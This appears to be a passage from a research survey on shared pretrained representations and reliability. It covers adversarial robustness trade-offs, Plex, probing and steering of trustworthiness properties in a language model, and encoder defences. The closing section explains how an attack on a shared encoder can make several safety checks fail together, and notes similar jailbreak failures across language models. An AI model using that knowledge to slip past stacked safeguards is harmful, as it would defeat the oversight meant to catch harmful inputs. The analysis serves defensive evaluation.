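In Kumano's construction, each layer makes one more term of the series $\mu, \Sigma\mu, \Sigma^2\mu, \dots$ available. For the two features above, two layers are enough to form either the robust weights, $0.995\mu - 0.495\Sigma\mu$, or the best clean weights, $101\mu - 100\Sigma\mu$. The same architecture can therefore represent either rule, and pretraining determines which one the model applies.

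The prompt in this setting specifies the task but not the risk of attack. So a model pretrained for attacks of size 0.538 would use the robust weights even when nobody attacks it, with 14% error instead of 1.3%. Kumano proves that this kind of loss in clean accuracy can persist with unlimited data. Robust prediction can also need more examples. When standard prediction needs only one example to come within a given distance of its best possible error, robust prediction needs a number of examples that grows with the square root of the number of features.

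Experiments on real images show a similar trade-off. Six-layer transformers with ordinary attention learned to tell pairs of classes apart and were then tested on new classes. On Caltech-256, adversarial pretraining raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy under attack rose from 27.6% to 52.8%, and clean accuracy fell from 77.4% to 67.0%.

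An earlier 2026 paper by Kumano and colleagues gave the first theoretical evidence of such transfer, but only for a single layer and features of two sizes. It also bounded an average margin, not the error rate. The newer result is much stronger but still assumes that all tasks share the same mean and covariance apart from the rotation. Real tasks such as reading X-rays and recognising traffic signs differ in which features are consistent, so a single rule learned in pretraining may suit them less well. Kumano also leaves open whether the approach is practical at the scale of current pretrained models.

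### One model on ten types of task

Experiments are needed to show how often the conflicts predicted by theory matter in practice. In 2022, Tran and colleagues built one model for images and one for text, both named Plex, and evaluated them on 10 types of task over 40 datasets. The tasks included calibration, detecting new classes, accuracy under distribution shift and learning from a few examples. Plex outperformed the specialised methods of the time on many of the datasets, without a separate anomaly score or other design specific to each goal.

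Several experiments changed one factor at a time. Larger models had higher average reliability scores, and so did image models with more pretraining data. With the same number of training steps, increasing the pretraining set from 300 million to 4 billion images raised ImageNet accuracy, measured with ten examples per class, from 73.0% to 74.6%.

Using BatchEnsemble, an efficient form of ensemble whose members share most of their weights, in both pretraining and fine-tuning worked better than using it in fine-tuning alone. But two final layers that improve uncertainty estimates worked about as well when added only in fine-tuning as when used in both stages. The text experiments used existing pretrained models and changed only the fine-tuning, so the evidence about BatchEnsemble in pretraining comes from images.

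A lower loss on the pretraining images went with a higher overall reliability score, with a correlation of −0.98. The correlation was −0.76 for the uncertainty tasks alone. Detection of new classes followed the pretraining loss closely, but calibration hardly did. A developer can therefore expect better pretraining to help with many goals, but should measure calibration separately.

Plex is weaker evidence for a shared representation than its breadth suggests. Tran and colleagues usually fine-tuned the model on each dataset, so the results show that one starting point can serve many goals, but not that one frozen encoder can. The ten types of task also exclude adversarial attacks, which cause the clearest conflict in the theory. The experiments varied size, data and ensembling rather than the pretraining objective, so they don't show whether another objective would serve the goals better.

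### Reading and steering language-model properties

A more direct test for language models is to keep the representation fixed and train a probe for each property. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, did this for 360 checkpoints from the pretraining of one 7-billion-parameter model. At every layer, they trained linear probes to separate true from false statements, toxic from harmless ones, stereotyped from fair ones, and texts that respect privacy from texts that don't. A fifth probe recognised sentences with the case of some letters changed.

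Accuracy rose early in pretraining and then fluctuated, and it was highest in the middle layers. One representation therefore contained usable information about all five properties. Sam and colleagues found that starting safety training early makes safe and harmful text easier to separate, which suggests that pretraining choices can strengthen such information.

A model can recognise a property and still behave badly. The probe for altered letters measures whether the alteration can be detected from the model's representation, while robustness requires the right answer despite the alteration. A representation unaffected by the alteration would fail the probe but might make the model more robust. A model also needs to recognise toxic language to avoid it, but the same ability may also help it write more.

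Qian and colleagues therefore also tried to change the behaviour of a chat model built on the same pretraining. They computed a steering vector $v$, the difference between the average representations of desirable and undesirable texts, and added a multiple of it to the representation $h$ while the model wrote:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Steering changes the score of a linear probe for another property by $\alpha\, w\cdot v$, where $w$ is the probe's weight vector. The score stays the same only if $w$ and $v$ are perpendicular. The table shows the effects of steering with vectors from a checkpoint halfway through pretraining.

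| Measure | No steering | Steered towards truth | Steered towards fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful and informative answers (%) | 37.3 | 68.4 | 28.5 |
| Toxic outputs (%, lower is better) | 9.2 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Privacy accuracy (%) | 50.6 | 61.8 | 50.6 |
| Fairness accuracy (%) | 53.8 | 50.0 | 58.0 |
| Accuracy with altered letters (%) | 57.6 | 52.3 | 53.9 |

Steering towards truth also reduced toxic outputs and improved the privacy score, but it lowered the fairness score. Steering towards fairness lowered truthfulness by almost nine points. Both lowered accuracy on sentences with altered letters. The goals clearly interact, but they may still be compatible. Each steering vector was the average difference between two groups of texts, which probably mixes several properties, and a vector chosen to leave the other scores unchanged might do better. The privacy, fairness and altered-letter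 tests used multiple-choice questions reduced to two options, so scores near 50% are close to guessing.

Several probes can read the same representation without affecting one another. Steering changes a vector that every later layer uses, so steering for one property can affect others. Monitoring several properties is therefore easier than controlling them all through the same layer.

### Defences for every task at once

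Recent work has tried to make an encoder robust once, so that developers don't have to repeat adversarial training for every task. One reason is that adversarial training is slow. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which ordinary training of a ResNet-18 took one hour and adversarial training took more than 20.

One defense leaves the pretrained model unchanged and puts a small network in front of it to clean up each image. This network learns to reconstruct images and to give an image and its attacked copy similar internal vectors. The theory resembles that of Nern and colleagues. If a contrastive loss keeps the two vectors close, and the rest of the system isn't too sensitive to small differences, the loss under attack stays close to the clean loss. But the rest of the system includes the undefended pretrained model, which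 may be very sensitive, so the guarantee could be weak. The clean-up network also trains on images from the later task, so it isn't fully general.

Changing the encoder itself can reduce clean accuracy. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, cite an earlier defence that raised accuracy under attack from 35.6% to 62.3% but lowered clean accuracy from 82.0% to 68.7%. Their own method, ZePAD, combines two public encoders that they fine-tune adversarially with a third that they train only on clean local images. The clean encoder tends to be more confident on clean images and the other two on attacked ones, so the system favours the more confident branch and doesn't have to be told whether an input has been altered.

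ZePAD largely preserved clean accuracy and in many cases improved it. With public encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy on traffic signs rose from 79.2% to 94.5%, while on STL-10, a set of ordinary photographs, it stayed at about 82.5%. The large gains may come mostly from the new encoder, which learns from local images that the public one has never seen. The adversarial fine-tuning in these comparisons also used data from the test task, so the results don't show whether a single round of tuning protects other tasks. ZePAD also needs three encoders, so its results are not evidence that one representation is enough.

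*Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) changes only the input. It reduces each colour channel to a few brightness levels, spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels, and blurs the result slightly. This disrupts the fine patterns that attacks depend on. The table shows results for a small frozen DINOv2 encoder under the strongest of the paper's three standard attacks.

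| Task | Clean, no defence | Attacked, no defence | Clean, with defence | Attacked, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy (%) | 94.9 | 0.4 | 90.8 | 79.6 |
| Segmentation overlap (%) | 79.3 | 21.3 | 72.1 | 64.6 |
| Depth error (lower is better) | 0.55 | 4.11 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Retrieval precision (%) | 84.5 | 0.6 | 77.1 | 71.6 |

One simple defence helped on all four tasks but reduced performance on clean images in each. Belousov and colleagues report that it also held up against attackers who knew it used rounding. However, those attackers had to approximate the gradient of the rounding step, and many earlier defences of this kind failed once researchers found a better attack. Blurring alone gave slightly better retrieval under attack, so the best setting still depends on the task.

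### Safeguards that fail together

A weakness in a shared encoder can affect every system built on it. In the DINOv2 experiment, Belousov and colleagues attacked each of four tasks separately. The results show that the encoder left all four vulnerable, but not that a single altered image would defeat them all. They also tested a model that answers questions about images and writes captions. An attack that targeted only the model's image encoder, and wasn't designed for either task, made both the answers and the captions worse.

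Joint failure matters most when one safeguard is supposed to catch the mistakes of another. Suppose three checks each miss 5% of harmful inputs. If they fail independently, all three miss the same input in $0.05^3 = 0.0125\%$ of cases. Now suppose that they share an encoder, and that 2% of harmful inputs distort its representation so badly that every check fails. To keep each check's overall failure rate at 5%, its failure rate on the remaining inputs has to be $0.03/0.98 = 3.1\%$. The probability that all three fail is then

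$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.031^3 \approx 2.0\%,$$

about 160 times as high. Separate tests would report the same 5% for each check in both cases. A developer can discover the difference only by testing the checks on the same inputs and counting how often they fail together.

Using a different encoder for at least one safeguard would reduce this risk if the encoders fail on different inputs. Chang and colleagues found that separately pretrained language models still had fairly similar jailbreak failures, so a second encoder probably offers some protection, but much less than the calculation for independent checks suggests. It also requires extra computation, which a single shared representation was meant to avoid.
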